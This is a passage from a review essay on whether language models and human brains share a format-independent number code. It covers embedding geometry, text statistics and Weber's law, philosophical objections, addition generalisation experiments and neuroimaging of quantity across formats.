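| 7 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | −40 |

"Two" and "dos" share no neighbours here, and the cosine between their rows is zero. But the best way to compress the four columns of counts into three keeps the contrast in the last column, along with each word's overall frequency and the difference between English and Spanish contexts. On that contrast, "two", "dos" and "2" share one value, and "seven", "siete" and "7" share the opposite value. Counts alone therefore produce a number feature shared across formats. The digits matter because they appear in both languages. Without their rows, a direction with opposite signs in English and Spanish would fit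 the counts just as well.

### English and Spanish number words in 2013

Researchers had noticed similarities between number words in different languages well before they could look for them inside transformers. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained English and Spanish embeddings separately. Separately trained embeddings don't share axes, so the vectors for "seven" and "siete" can't be compared directly. Only the relative positions of words within each language can match.

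Mikolov and colleagues plotted "one" to "five" in two dimensions, did the same for "uno" to "cinco", and found similar arrangements. By itself the plot is weak evidence, since it has only five points per language and they rotated it by hand to bring out the likeness. Their translation experiments provide more. They took the 5,000 most frequent English words **x** with their Spanish translations **z** and looked for one matrix *W* that minimised the total error:

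Σ ‖*W***x** − **z**‖²

They then applied *W* to the next 1,000 English words. The Spanish word nearest to the result was the correct translation for 33 percent of the words, and the nearest five included it for 51 percent. With much more training text, these figures rose to 53 and 75 percent. The digits that served as a bridge in the previous example did not contribute to the first set of results, because Mikolov and colleagues had replaced every numeral in that text with a single token.

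A later study, *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018), fitted separate matrices to different neighbourhoods of words and found that the matrices differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were. One matrix therefore doesn't fit the whole vocabulary, and the likeness between languages is only approximate.

Mikolov and colleagues attributed the similar arrangement of word embeddings across languages to concepts that all languages share because they are "grounded in the real world", such as a cat being smaller than a dog. This is compatible with the co-occurrence view. The world, and perhaps people's sense of number, influences what people write, and the embeddings learn the resulting regularities from the text. But their explanation does not show why number words have any regular arrangement in the first place.

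### Why a sequence turns into a curve

*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) called it an open question how training gives word vectors their numerical content. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues give an answer for ordered sequences in general in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). Other researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and Karkada and colleagues derive both shapes from co-occurrence.

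They begin with a regularity in Wikipedia. How much more often than chance two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February behave much like November and December. They call this translation symmetry, and write it as

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) *C*(distance between *i* and *j*)

where *C* is some function of distance alone. To build embeddings, they replace PMI with a close approximation whose values stay between −2 and 2. For the entries 0.41 and −0.69 in the first example, it gives 0.40 and −0.67.

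Consider the part of the table that pairs months with months. Because only the interval matters, each row is the row above it moved along by one place, with December wrapping round to January. Now take a wave that completes a whole number of cycles in a year, and multiply it by this table. The result is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the wave, which is the same wave at a different height. The waves are therefore the natural components of the table, and factoring the table recovers them. If θ is a month's angle on a twelve-month dial, its embedding is proportional to

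[*a*₁ cos θ, *a*₁ sin θ, *a*₂ cos 2θ, *a*₂ sin 2θ, …]

This is a Fourier representation, a sum of waves. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence declines roughly exponentially as the interval grows, which makes the slow waves large and the fast ones small. A plot of the first two components, which are the largest, therefore shows a circle, and the smaller components add ripples.

Years and number lines have ends, so the waves no longer join up. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for a table whose entries decline as exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how quickly they decline. The components are still sines and cosines that get smaller as their frequency rises, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. Together they form an open, rippled curve. For the years 1700 to 2020, the predicted curve was close to that of Wikipedia embeddings, except for kinks at the two world wars. The symmetry weakens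 there because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years.

The theory also explains why linear probes work. In the open-ended case, the slowest wave rises steadily from one end of the sequence to the other, so it gives a rough position, and each further wave makes the estimate more precise. A probe that recovers a number's size from a language model may therefore rely on structure that comes from co-occurrence in text.

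Karkada and colleagues name number lines as an example of the open-ended case, but they tested only years. The basic theory alone would not explain compression, the closer spacing of larger numbers. If the co-occurrence of two numbers depends on their difference, the theory puts 8 and 9 as far apart as 1 and 2. To match people's size effect, in which 8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 1 and 2, co-occurrence would have to depend on the ratio instead. The theory works with either, and the text determines which applies.

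The other shared feature is the periodic pattern in which 7 resembles 17. A smooth exponential decline does not produce a distinct wave that repeats every ten numbers. *Convergent Evolution* nonetheless found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GloVe and FastText as well as in large language models, and even in a list of how often each numeral occurs. Simple text statistics can evidently produce such peaks too, though the frequency list contains no co-occurrence information.

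The theory can also account for differences in format. Karkada and colleagues analyse words that have a place in a sequence and other binary attributes, assuming that each affects co-occurrence independently. The PMI table then splits into one part for the place and one for each attribute. If one attribute is whether a number is written as a digit or a word, "7" and "seven" will match in the part for place and differ in the part for format. Gould and colleagues found much the same split in Pythia when they separated a token's place in its sequence from its kind. This split would also explain how two signs could share a feature and still fail the tests of Naik and colleagues.

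### The match with language models

Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. As predicted, the activations for months formed a circle and those for years formed an open curve.

The departures from the predictions are also informative. In ordinary word embeddings, "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma it starts off the circle too, but moves closer to its place on the circle with each layer if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Gemma also splits years into digits, so its representations of years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, are more alike than the theory predicts. Splitting numbers into digits presumably affects other numerals too.

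Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to symmetries other than shifts along a line or circle. They applied it to the chords in 371 Bach chorales, where the predicted chord positions matched the learned ones with a cosine of 0.98. They also recovered a rough map of the sky from four astronomy books, with an average cosine of 0.55 between the estimated and true positions of celestial objects. They are more cautious about language models, writing only that activations "might be described by the same rule".

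### Removing the sentences that join two months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together. They set all 144 entries in the table that pair one month with another to the level expected by chance, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left "May" out of the analysis because of its other meaning). The dot products between the month embeddings came close to the original values of the entries they had replaced.

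Information about the order of the months came from the other words in the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order. As a control, Karkada and colleagues used the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, and could not recover the order from them.

To explain this, they suppose that a hidden variable *t*, the time of year, influences which words writers use:

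*P*(word | *t*) = *P*(word) [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*₀)]

Here *t*₀ is the time of year when the word is most common, and *g* describes how its use falls off on either side. The explanation assumes that every seasonal word has a single peak, that *g* has the same symmetric shape for all of them, and that the peaks are spread evenly over the year. It also assumes that, once the time of year is fixed, the choice of one word doesn't affect the choice of another. Finally, it assumes that there are many seasonal words. The main components of the table grow in proportion to the number of these words, while the erased block always has 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words, erasing the block makes almost no difference.

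For numbers, the hidden variable would presumably be the amount a writer has in mind, and there is some evidence that this influences word choice. Naik and colleagues found, in a million sentences from Wikipedia and news reports, that words such as "percent" and "July" were characteristic of the text after the numbers 1 to 10, while "census", "election" and "refugees" were more typical after large numbers. But the assumption of one smooth peak is less plausible for numbers than for seasons. "Eyes" appears with 2 much more often than with 3, and "days" probably appears with 7 more often than with 6 or 8 because of the week. The model may fit broad classes of size better than it fits neighbouring numbers.

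This explanation also brings the two views closer together. If amount is the hidden variable, then the embeddings have recovered it from its effects on the whole vocabulary, and a defender of the conceptual view could reasonably call that learning a concept. Karkada and colleagues write that language models "develop a form of perceptual grounding", citing the arrangement of colours in a wheel. But the same mathematics also recovers seasons, chords and the positions of stars. It gives each word a place in an ordering or on a map, which is less than being able to compare amounts or add them.

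### What a theory of embeddings leaves out

The co-occurrence account is most secure for a transformer's token embeddings. It fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that arithmetic expressions and their exact translations resemble each other most in the early and middle layers. When Štefánik and colleagues gave six language models numbers in ordinary sentences, probes that assumed a wave-like code could recover the numbers from later layers too, so some of the structure lasts. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones. Later layers may therefore build on this geometry. Experiments that alter the training text can test how much of the geometry depends on co-occurrence.

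But a word embedding is a single fixed vector, and a transformer changes its vectors according to context. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain one such change, the correction of "May". Years raise the same problem. Gemma reads 1776 as four separate digits, so it has no embedding for the year. Yet by the last digit, the vector lies near the right place on the curve, so earlier layers must have combined the digits. The theory predicts the shape of the curve but doesn't describe how those layers combine the digits.

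Co-occurrence leaves more unexplained in arithmetic. It can explain why a direction taken from "three" and "two" also affects the digits in an equation, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, because both formats may have acquired that direction from text, but it cannot explain how a network adds two long numbers whose sum never appeared in its training text. Karkada and colleagues suggest dividing the study of networks along these lines, with one programme to explain how such geometry arises and another how a network uses it.

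Co-occurrence also does not fully explain how a transformer compares numbers. It might place the embeddings of "7" and "five" on one line, but those embeddings would be the same whether later layers used that line or relied on separate methods for digits and words.

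## The case that text statistics already carry human number knowledge

On a third view, learning co-occurrence and acquiring a concept of quantity are compatible. People with a sense of quantity wrote the text, so the contexts in which they used "seven" may already follow the structure of their number concepts. A network that learned only those contexts would then acquire something of the concept too. This view adds to the idea that the amount a writer has in mind influences the surrounding words. The added claim is that the influence comes from the writer's compressed sense of the amount, so the text itself should show the distance, size and ratio effects.

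### Weber's law in word vectors

Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, looked for the three effects in ordinary text. They used CBOW, which learns word vectors by predicting each word from the two words on each side. They trained it on 2.8 billion words of English from web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. They compared the vectors for "two" to "twenty", which form 171 pairs, and left out "one" because it is often a pronoun.

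The cosine distance between the vectors for two number words rose with the difference between the numbers, with a correlation of 0.76, so English writers use "five" more like "six" than like "nine". The correlation was still 0.74 when Rinaldi and Marelli controlled for how often the two words shared a sentence, so phrases such as "two or three" don't explain it.

For the size effect, they measured the variance of the 400 entries in each vector. They interpret higher variance as a sign that a word occurs in more diverse contexts and so has a less precise use. Variance rose with the size of the number (correlation of 0.82).

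Finally, they used the distance between two vectors and the variance of each to predict the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. These three measures accounted for 80 percent of the variance in the ratio, about as much as in experiments where people compare number words. The frequencies of the two words alone accounted for 77 percent, and adding the vector measures raised this to 85 percent. The same analysis explained only 25 percent for months and between 11 and 37 percent for weekdays, depending on whether the week began on Monday or Sunday.

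Rinaldi and Marelli replicated the ratio result in Dutch, German, Italian, French, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Esperanto. They included Esperanto because it is a constructed language from the nineteenth century and has had little time for cultural evolution. However, most people who write Esperanto presumably learned to use numbers in another language first.

The evidence for a distance effect is strong, but the ratio result is weaker than the title suggests. A regression can largely reconstruct the ratio of two numbers from their difference and some indication of their size, whether or not the scale is compressed. For the 171 pairs from 2 to 20, a linear regression on the two plain, evenly spaced numbers explains 94 percent of the variance in the ratio. The result therefore shows that the vectors contain information about both distance and size, but not that "two" is as far from "four" as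 "four" is from "eight", which Weber's law requires. A direct test would measure whether vector distance follows the logarithm of the ratio more closely than it follows the plain difference. The comparison with months is also a little unfair, since numbering them from 1 to 12 puts December as far as possible from January.

Rinaldi and Marelli conclude that the approximate number system, which is close to Dehaene's analog quantity code, is active whenever people use number words, and that its properties influence which words people choose. They concede that they have no causal account of this influence, or of how number words can have exact meanings while their pattern of use is approximate.

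### From text to people's comparisons

If text reflects people's number sense, measures taken from text should predict what people do. In a follow-up, *Toward a unified account of nonsymbolic and symbolic representations of number*, Rinaldi, Parente and Marelli (2022) found that such measures predicted how well people compared both number words and arrays of dots. The measures were better predictors than the true numerical ratio for number words, but worse for dots.

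This difference would be unexpected if both tasks relied on a single quantity code. Rinaldi and colleagues explain it by efficient coding, the principle that a system's ability to tell things apart reflects the statistics of the environment it learned in. People learn number words mostly from language and dots from sight, and the two environments have similar but not identical statistics.

In 2019, the similarity between text and people was taken as evidence that an older sense of quantity had shaped language. Under efficient coding, people may also acquire part of their ratio effect for number words from the language they hear and read. A network trained on the same language would resemble them for the same reason. The pattern would still be humanlike, but we could learn little from it about a format-independent code.

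### Why "24" is more common than "26"

The frequency of number words is simpler evidence than their contexts, and researchers have studied it for longer. In 1992 Dehaene and Jacques Mehler found that number words generally become less frequent as the numbers grow, with peaks at round numbers. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, repeated the analysis for 1 to 99 using Google's database of books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/*n*², so "eight" should be about a quarter as common as "four". Digits had almost the same frequency profile as words, with a correlation of 0.97. A network could therefore learn the same pattern separately from digits and from number words.

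They also found smaller peaks at numbers with small prime factors. Writers use 24 (2×2×2×3) more often than 26 (2×13), and 36 more often than 34. The familiarity of the component words can't explain both results, because "four" is in the more common number of the first pair but the less common number of the second.

Pajot and colleagues explain the profile by supposing that people build every number from 1 by adding and multiplying, and that they use a number less if it takes more work to build. In one version of their model, the frequency *f* of a number *n* is the larger of two quantities:

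- the highest value of *f*(*i*) *f*(*j*) *c*₊ among pairs with *i* + *j* = *n*
- the highest value of *f*(*i*) *f*(*j*) *c*ₓ among pairs with *i* × *j* = *n*

Here *c*₊ and *c*ₓ are the weights of the two operations, and a smaller weight penalizes an operation more. Multiplication gives 24 a short route, 4×6, while the best route to 26 is to add one to 25. This model accounted for 83 percent of the variance in log frequency, hardly more than the 82 percent from a straight line on logarithmic axes, although the line has no peaks. The model missed the high frequency of multiples of ten, so Pajot and colleagues added a tendency to round, such as writing "twenty" for 23. They made rounding less likely with distance on a logarithmic scale, using a precision taken from experiments on the perception of sets. With rounding added, the model accounted for 96 percent of the variance.

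If Pajot and colleagues are right, books contain signs of two human ways of handling number, an exact one that combines small numbers and an approximate one that rounds on a compressed scale. Other researchers attribute the 1/*n*² decline to how often people need to mention each amount. Pajot and colleagues object that this assumes the curve instead of explaining it. They accept that convenience may have contributed to some peaks, since eggs pack neatly in boxes of 6, 12 or 24, but they think the same psychology produced such conventions. They also note that the French word for "centipede" means "thousand feet", although centipedes have far fewer.

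In *Learning that numbers are the same, while learning that they are different*, Willits, Jones and Landy (2016) examined speech to children in seven million words of transcripts from American families. Nearby numbers tended to occur together, and the range of neighbours widened as the numbers grew, as a compressed scale would suggest. But the teens formed a cluster in which even "thirteen" and "nineteen" occurred together far more than by chance. "Six" went with "thirty" because of clock times, and "nineteen" with "ninety" because of dates. The statistics of language evidently reflect clock times, dates and base ten as well as any number line.

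### The structure of the concept, or a trace of it

Even if text reflects human number sense, it is unclear what a network gains by learning these patterns. It may acquire the structure of the concept of number, and so at least part of the concept, or only a trace left by people who have the concept.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend the stronger reading with an analogy. Gravity produced the moon's movements, so an astronomer can infer a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon. Similarly, human concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text. They add that mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a complicated system from a single measurement repeated over time, so text may reveal more than its simple form suggests.

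The analogy also supports the weaker reading. A table of the moon's positions conforms to the law of gravity, but it isn't a theory of gravity and can't predict a comet's path. The vectors in Rinaldi and Marelli's study are closer to the table. They came from a network that fills in missing words using one hidden layer and has no procedure for adding two numbers or choosing the larger one. A transformer has many more layers in which it could develop such procedures, but distance effects inside it can't show that it has, because the simple network's vectors have those effects too.

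### Numbers as places in a sequence

The stronger reading has unusual support in the case of number, because some philosophers hold that a number is nothing more than its position in a structure. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Both learn that 1 is the set whose only member is the empty set, ∅. Ernie's parents tell him that each later number is the set containing the previous number and all of its members. Johnny's tell him that it contains the previous number alone. They therefore disagree about 3:

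Ernie: 3 = {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}

Johnny: 3 = {{{∅}}}

The children agree on every sum and on how to count marbles, but disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Since nothing in arithmetic or counting could settle this, Benacerraf concludes that numbers are not sets or any other kind of object. To be 3 is just to come after 2 and before 4 in the sequence. "Two", "zwei", "deux" and "2" are alike because they mark the same place in a system, and they need not all name some further thing.

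A structuralist would regard place in a sequence as what matters for arithmetic, provided the network also had the rest of the structure. On that view, a cross-format feature for place looks much more like a number concept. This weakens one objection to the features that Gould and colleagues found in Pythia, which was that they seemed to encode place and not amount.

Benacerraf supports this case only in part, because he distinguishes reciting numbers, as a patient does while going under ether, from counting things. He insists, against the philosopher W. V. Quine, that an account of number must cover both. A network that had only the order of the number words could recite them but not count. To count, it would also have to match the words to the members of a set, which text allows in some cases, such as the names in a list.

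Structuralism is also hard to reconcile with the findings about Weber's law, because the whole numbers are evenly spaced. McCloskey's exact code has their structure as fully as any human mind does, so the argument may show that a network has numbers without giving any reason to call them humanlike.

Piantadosi and Hill offer a broader theory that avoids this problem. On a conceptual-role account, a word's meaning comes mainly from how its concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass or take the form of a radio tag, and people would still recognise it by its connection with payment, letters and delivery. For a person, the role of "eight" could include coming after seven and being easy to confuse with nine. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models have captured parts of such roles. They hold that one can't tell which parts from the training data or the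 architecture, only by examining how the models' internal states relate to each other.

### Grounding and the octopus

The best-known objection is that learning how words relate to each other doesn't teach what they refer to. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and these intentions are about something outside language. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to predict their messages. It can pass for one of them in small talk, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can't help when the other asks about building a coconut catapult, and more messages would not change that. By the same argument, the octopus could learn that "seven" comes between "six" and "eight" and still be unable to pick out seven coconuts.

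Part of their case is now outdated. They prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals", got no correct answer in five attempts, and suggested that the problem was beyond any system trained only to predict text. Later language models do such sums easily. But the answer to a sum is itself made of words or digits, so this success doesn't answer their argument about coconuts.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is only one part of a word's role, and that words such as "justice" work without it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "prime number" as another concept that people don't ground directly in perception. The survey also describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that uses his name, and that language models may inherit reference from the same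 community. These replies work better for large or abstract numbers than for seven, because people can see seven coconuts, and the quantity code is supposed to connect the word "seven" with what they see.

A more promising reply is that text may leave very little grounding to be done. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a simple linear map can bring vectors learned from text close to vectors learned from images, and takes this as evidence that text contains implicit grounding. Fitting such a map normally requires at least a few matched examples. Number would need fewer than most subjects because the counting sequence has a first member and only one direction, whereas a colour wheel looks the same when rotated, so a learner must find out how it is oriented. If the octopus learned that "one" goes with a single coconut and that each later word goes with one more,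 it could work out the rest, but a numeral's position among other numerals doesn't supply that information.

### "Plus", "quus" and longer sums

A different objection grants the network its relations among words and asks how they could extend to new cases. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, take it from Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Every answer they have given fits addition, but it also fits another function, "quus":

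*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

When people are asked for 68 plus 57, they say 125. Kripke's sceptic asks what in their past use of "plus" shows that they should not have said 5. Text is also a finite record of use, so on this argument it can't determine whether "plus" stands for addition or for another function that fits the same record. A network that matched the record perfectly might have learned either function.

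The obvious reply is that people's past use is also finite, so the argument gives no reason to credit people with a rule and deny it to networks. Kripke's answer is that a community corrects its members. Barman and colleagues think this favours people, since a language model under test faces only a fixed list of answers. But they also recognise that corrections establish which answers are right without explaining how a speaker can give them. The argument therefore leaves open whether people and networks differ internally.

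Their experiments are more informative on that point. They trained language models on 50,000 addition problems and then tested them on numbers with more digits than any in training. Some models also had either embeddings that encode each number's value or position markers that line up the digits in columns.

| Model and extra help | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
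|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, none | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, number embeddings | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, none | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, number embeddings | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie 7B, none | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie 7B, number embeddings | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

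Random errors at a steady rate would not produce this pattern, because one or two more digits would then lower accuracy by only a few percentage points. A lack of number features does not fully explain it either. In the Llama model without number embeddings, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from the internal state only 13 percent of the time. Adding the embeddings and the training that went with them raised this to 85 percent, but the model still failed on longer sums.

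These small models had to give the answer without writing out any working, and few people could add two 20-digit numbers that way either. Barman and colleagues also acknowledge that longer sums test whether a network can represent long numerals as well as whether it can add. In a separate test, they gave larger models a column-by-column rule and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3 32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those answers came with correct steps, and its accuracy fell to 39 percent at 35 digits. The column markers helped most with length in Qwen3 0.6B, and they came from the experimenters, not from text. This fits poorly with the stronger reading, which holds that text should have supplied the structure that lets addition extend to longer numbers.

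### Effect on the five-step argument

This view weakens step 3, the premise that shared features and the human quantity code do the same job. Much of the evidence for that premise consists of distance, size and ratio effects in a network's internal states. If vectors from a simple word-prediction network show a distance effect even though the network has no means of comparing numbers, the same effect in a transformer is poor evidence that its features are used to compare numbers.

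This view helps answer one doubt about step 5, the inference from human text to humanlike processing. The doubt was that any likeness might come from the network's design or the demands of arithmetic. CBOW has a very simple design and does no arithmetic, so text is the most plausible source of the patterns that Rinaldi and Marelli found. But those patterns concern representation, so they don't establish the humanlike processing that step 5 requires.

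## Whether the human brain has one quantity code for all formats

The argument that shared number features are humanlike depends on digits, number words and sets of objects all activating one quantity code in the human brain. This idea is part of the triple-code model, but many researchers doubt it, and experiments have given conflicting results. If people have several codes, a transformer that uses the same features across formats may be less humanlike than it first appears.

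### Distance effects, priming and adaptation

Supporters of a common code usually locate it in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe on each side of the brain. The distance effect occurs with digits, words and dots, but this is fairly weak evidence for a common code, because separate codes could each produce the effect. A more informative test is whether a number in one format affects how people process a number in another.

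Priming experiments present one number just before another. If the first number makes the second easier to process, or reduces the brain's response to it, the two probably share some stage of processing. Rączy and colleagues found such priming in the left intraparietal cortex between numbers people read by touch and digits they saw. But the shared stage may not involve quantity, since people may silently name both numbers.

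Adaptation experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. A brain region's response declines when the same stimulus keeps appearing. Experimenters therefore repeat a number until the response falls, then show a new stimulus. If the response stays low, the region does not distinguish the new stimulus from the repeated one.

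*Automatic integration of numerical formats examined with frequency-tagged EEG* (Marinova, Georges and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Manuela Piazza and colleagues ran in 2007. Participants passively viewed dots, number symbols or a mixture, then saw a stimulus that could differ in number or notation. The response in the intraparietal sulcus stayed low if the new number was close to the old one and recovered if it was far away, whatever the notation. A distance effect that crosses formats is much harder to explain with separate codes, but the result has not been easy to replicate. Marinova and colleagues report that in 2011 Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues found no adaptation across notations in the parietal cortex, and that in other studies parietal regions responded to a change of format but not of number.

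### The dispute over "abstract"

*Numerical representation in the parietal lobes* (Cohen Kadosh and Walsh, 2009) challenged the common code, arguing that the representation of number is "primarily non-abstract" and that different groups of parietal neurons support it. Brain imaging can't easily rule this out because a voxel, the smallest unit of a scan, contains many neurons. If neurons that respond to digits sit beside neurons that respond to dots, the voxel will respond to both formats even though no single neuron in it does.

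The journal published several replies. Pesenti and Andres (2009), in *Common mistakes about numerical representations*, argued that Cohen Kadosh and Walsh, like many others in the field, used inaccurate definitions of "abstract" and "non-abstract", and so had no compelling evidence against the abstract view. Jessica Cantlon and colleagues replied that infants and animals already represent number abstractly, and that much of the evidence against abstraction was neutral. Piazza and Izard (2009), in *What is an (abstract) neural representation of quantity?*, called the definitions "overly shallow" and incompatible with what neuroscientists know about neural coding.

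The problem with the definitions is easier to see in an invented example. Suppose two neurons fire at the following rates.

| Stimulus | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 7 | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Seven dots | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| The digit 8 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Eight dots | 12 | 14 | 26 |

Both neurons' responses depend on format, but the sum of their responses depends only on the number, and another part of the brain could read that sum. The pair therefore has an abstract code if the definition only requires that such a readout be possible, but not if it requires individual neurons whose responses don't depend on format.

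Reading a feature from a transformer's activations means taking a weighted sum of many units, much like A + B. Someone who looks for single neurons in brains but for directions in transformers is therefore holding brains to a stricter standard.

The lenient standard can also be too weak, because an experimenter could choose weights that gave the same sum for digits and dots even if the two formats activated entirely separate neurons. A fairer test is to fit the weights to one format and apply them unchanged to another.

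### Decoding one format from another

Several groups have run this test with fMRI. They train a classifier on one format to identify which number a person saw from the pattern of activity across voxels, then test it on the other format. The early results disagreed. According to Marinova and colleagues, Jessica Bulthé and colleagues classified dots from activity in the intraparietal sulcus with about 77 percent accuracy, but got less than 57 percent for digits and for transfer between digits and dots.

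Wilkey, Conrad and colleagues (2020) found transfer in a larger study, *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI*. They scanned 39 adults with a stronger magnet than most laboratories use, which gives a cleaner signal. The participants saw 2, 4, 6 or 8 as dots or as a digit. In one task they identified the number, and in another they judged whether it was above or below 5. In both parietal lobes, classifiers trained on dots recognised digits at better than the chance rate of 25 percent, and classifiers trained on digits also recognised dots at better than chance. Transfer also succeeded in part of the left frontal lobe when averaged over the two directions.

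This is good evidence that the two formats share something, but it may not be quantity. In the identification task, each number had its own button, which was the same for dots and digits, so a classifier could have learned which finger the person was about to move. Wilkey and colleagues checked for this in the comparison task, where 2 and 4 shared a button, as did 6 and 8. The classifier's errors depended on how close the numbers were, not on the buttons. However, this check pooled the two formats and did not cover the identification task. When the researchers analysed the comparison task alone, transfer between formats succeeded only in the left parietal lobe. Participants may also have thought of the word "four" on seeing either four dots or the digit 4. The shared-output explanation raises a similar doubt about transformers.

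### Maps of quantity in the cortex

Other researchers have mapped where the brain represents each number. Near the surface of the cortex, patches that respond most to one dot lie next to patches that respond most to two, and so on. The response of a patch that prefers the number μ follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

response to *n* ∝ exp[−(log *n* − log μ)² / 2σ²]

Here σ sets the width of the curve, and the response depends on the ratio of *n* to μ, as Weber's law requires.

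If digits and dots shared a code, digits should activate the same maps as dots. Cai, Hofstetter and Dumoulin (2023), in *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers*, first located six dot maps in each hemisphere of seven adults. The same people then viewed a series of digits and pressed a button whenever the number rose by one. Only the map where the temporal and occipital lobes meet responded to digits, and it showed a preference for particular digits only in the left hemisphere. The triple-code model suggests that the parietal maps should respond too, but they did not. The sample was small, although each person completed many scanning runs. Participants could also have done the task by knowing the order of the digits, without any sense of amount.

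The most favourable recent evidence for a parietal number line comes from Dehaene's own group. Valério, Debray and colleagues (2026), in *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain*, asked 20 adults to compare each number in a series with the one before. The series contained the integers 0 to 5 and six fractions from 1/4 to 5/2. Of the two components that best summarised the brain activity, one separated fractions from integers and the other put all twelve numbers in nearly perfect order of size. The pattern for 1/4 was closer to the pattern for 0 than to the pattern for 4, so the regions involved were not just responding to the digits on the screen.

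In the front part of the intraparietal sulcus and the cortex beside it, sites that responded most to small integers also tended to respond most to small fractions, with a correlation of 0.69. Across all the regions that respond to mathematics, the correlation was only 0.09, so the shared map seems to be quite local. The experiment shows that educated adults can put different kinds of number on one scale when a task requires it. Because the fractions and integers were both written in digits, it does not test whether dots and words are put on the same scale.

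Even quantities that people perceive directly may not share a single code. In *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps*, Jeong, Soch and colleagues (2026) presented one to five dots or one to five beeps to twelve adults. Responses to both followed the logarithmic bell curve, but no region with a map for dots had one for beeps. The signal was much weaker for beeps (up to 0.75 percent) than for dots (up to 3 percent), so the scanner may have missed some overlap. Still, the result illustrates how separate representations can have the same geometry, so finding a compressed scale for digits and another for words inside a transformer would not show that it uses one scale for both.

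### Integration without a task

Most of these experiments required people to think about numbers, and comparing or naming them may connect formats that would otherwise stay separate. Marinova and colleagues tried to avoid this by recording brain waves (electroencephalography, or EEG) while 19 students only watched numbers appear, ten per second. Every eighth number was above 5, and the rest were below 5. If the brain registers this difference in size, the recording should contain a rhythm at 1.25 cycles per second, one eighth of the presentation rate. In the control condition, small and large numbers appeared in random order.

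The rhythm appeared for dots, digits and German number words. It also appeared when the stream mixed digits with words or words with dots, but not reliably when it mixed digits with dots.

This result is odd if there is one common code, because if digits and words activate the same code, and words and dots do too, then digits and dots should as well. Marinova and colleagues infer that some formats are linked directly and others only indirectly, which would fit a system in which number words connect digits to quantities. But the response was also weak when digits appeared alone, reaching significance in only one of three groups of electrodes. The mixture of digits and dots may have failed simply because digits produce a weak signal at this speed.

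The title of a 2013 study, *Single-digit Arabic numbers do not automatically activate magnitude representations*, states a stronger conclusion. Using a task in which people judge whether two numbers are the same or different, the study tested whether the physical similarity of the digits could explain effects that earlier researchers had attributed to the numbers' magnitude. If its conclusion is right, adults can recognise a digit without retrieving its quantity, and they use the format-independent code only for certain tasks.

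### Single neurons

Recording from individual neurons avoids the problem of mixed voxels, and is possible in patients with epilepsy when surgeons have implanted electrodes. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. The nine patients were doing simple sums with the numbers 1 to 5, shown as dots or digits.

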